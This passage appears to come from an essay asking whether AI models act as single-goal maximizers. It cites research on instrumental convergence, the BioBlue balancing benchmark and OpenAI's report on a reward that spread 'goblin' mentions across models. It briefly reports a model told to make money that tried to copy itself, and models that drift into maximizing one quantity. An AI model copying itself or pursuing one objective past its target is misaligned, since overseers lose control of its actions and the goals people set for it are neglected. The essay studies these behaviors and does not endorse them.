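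Fitting utilities does better because it exposes circular trades. It could therefore distinguish a consistent agent with many goals from an inconsistent one, as long as the agent's answers reflect its real choices. But it doesn't show whether a consistent agent has one goal or many, because an agent can be consistent either way.

### Giving models something to balance

In some tests, the testers give a model its goals and watch how it pursues them, so if the model has a single goal, it is because they gave it one. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) compares models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. In one example, a model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself. Despite the title, the study is about instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on having one goal.

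The BioBlue benchmark (2025) bears more directly on the number of goals. It tests whether models in long simulations can keep a quantity near a target, or balance several objectives, without starting to maximize one quantity. In the reported results, models often manage well at first but later start maximizing one quantity, usually without recovering. This behavior can involve two separate failures. A model that keeps adding to a quantity after reaching the target is treating a goal that can be satisfied as one that can't, and a model that neglects the other objectives is treating several goals as one.

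Both failures resemble the paperclip maximizer's behavior, but the change in behavior partway through a run is evidence against coherence. If nothing in the simulation has changed, a model that balances two objectives in the first half of a run and ignores one in the second half isn't following one utility function throughout. It may be repeating a pattern in its own recent actions. Both studies tested models that are now at least a year old, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

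### The goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models came to mention goblins more often. After the company released GPT-5.1, the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins.

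The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. But during training, goblins also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate as with them. Some of the answers containing goblins then became training material for later models, and GPT-5.5 had the habit of mentioning goblins even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

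OpenAI concludes that "model behavior is shaped by many small incentives". GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins are a small, harmless case of the stray preferences that Soares and Yudkowsky expect training to produce. We don't know whether the model wanted to mention goblins in any sense or only had a verbal habit. Either way, it kept writing software and answering questions, though it mentioned goblins more than anyone had asked it to.
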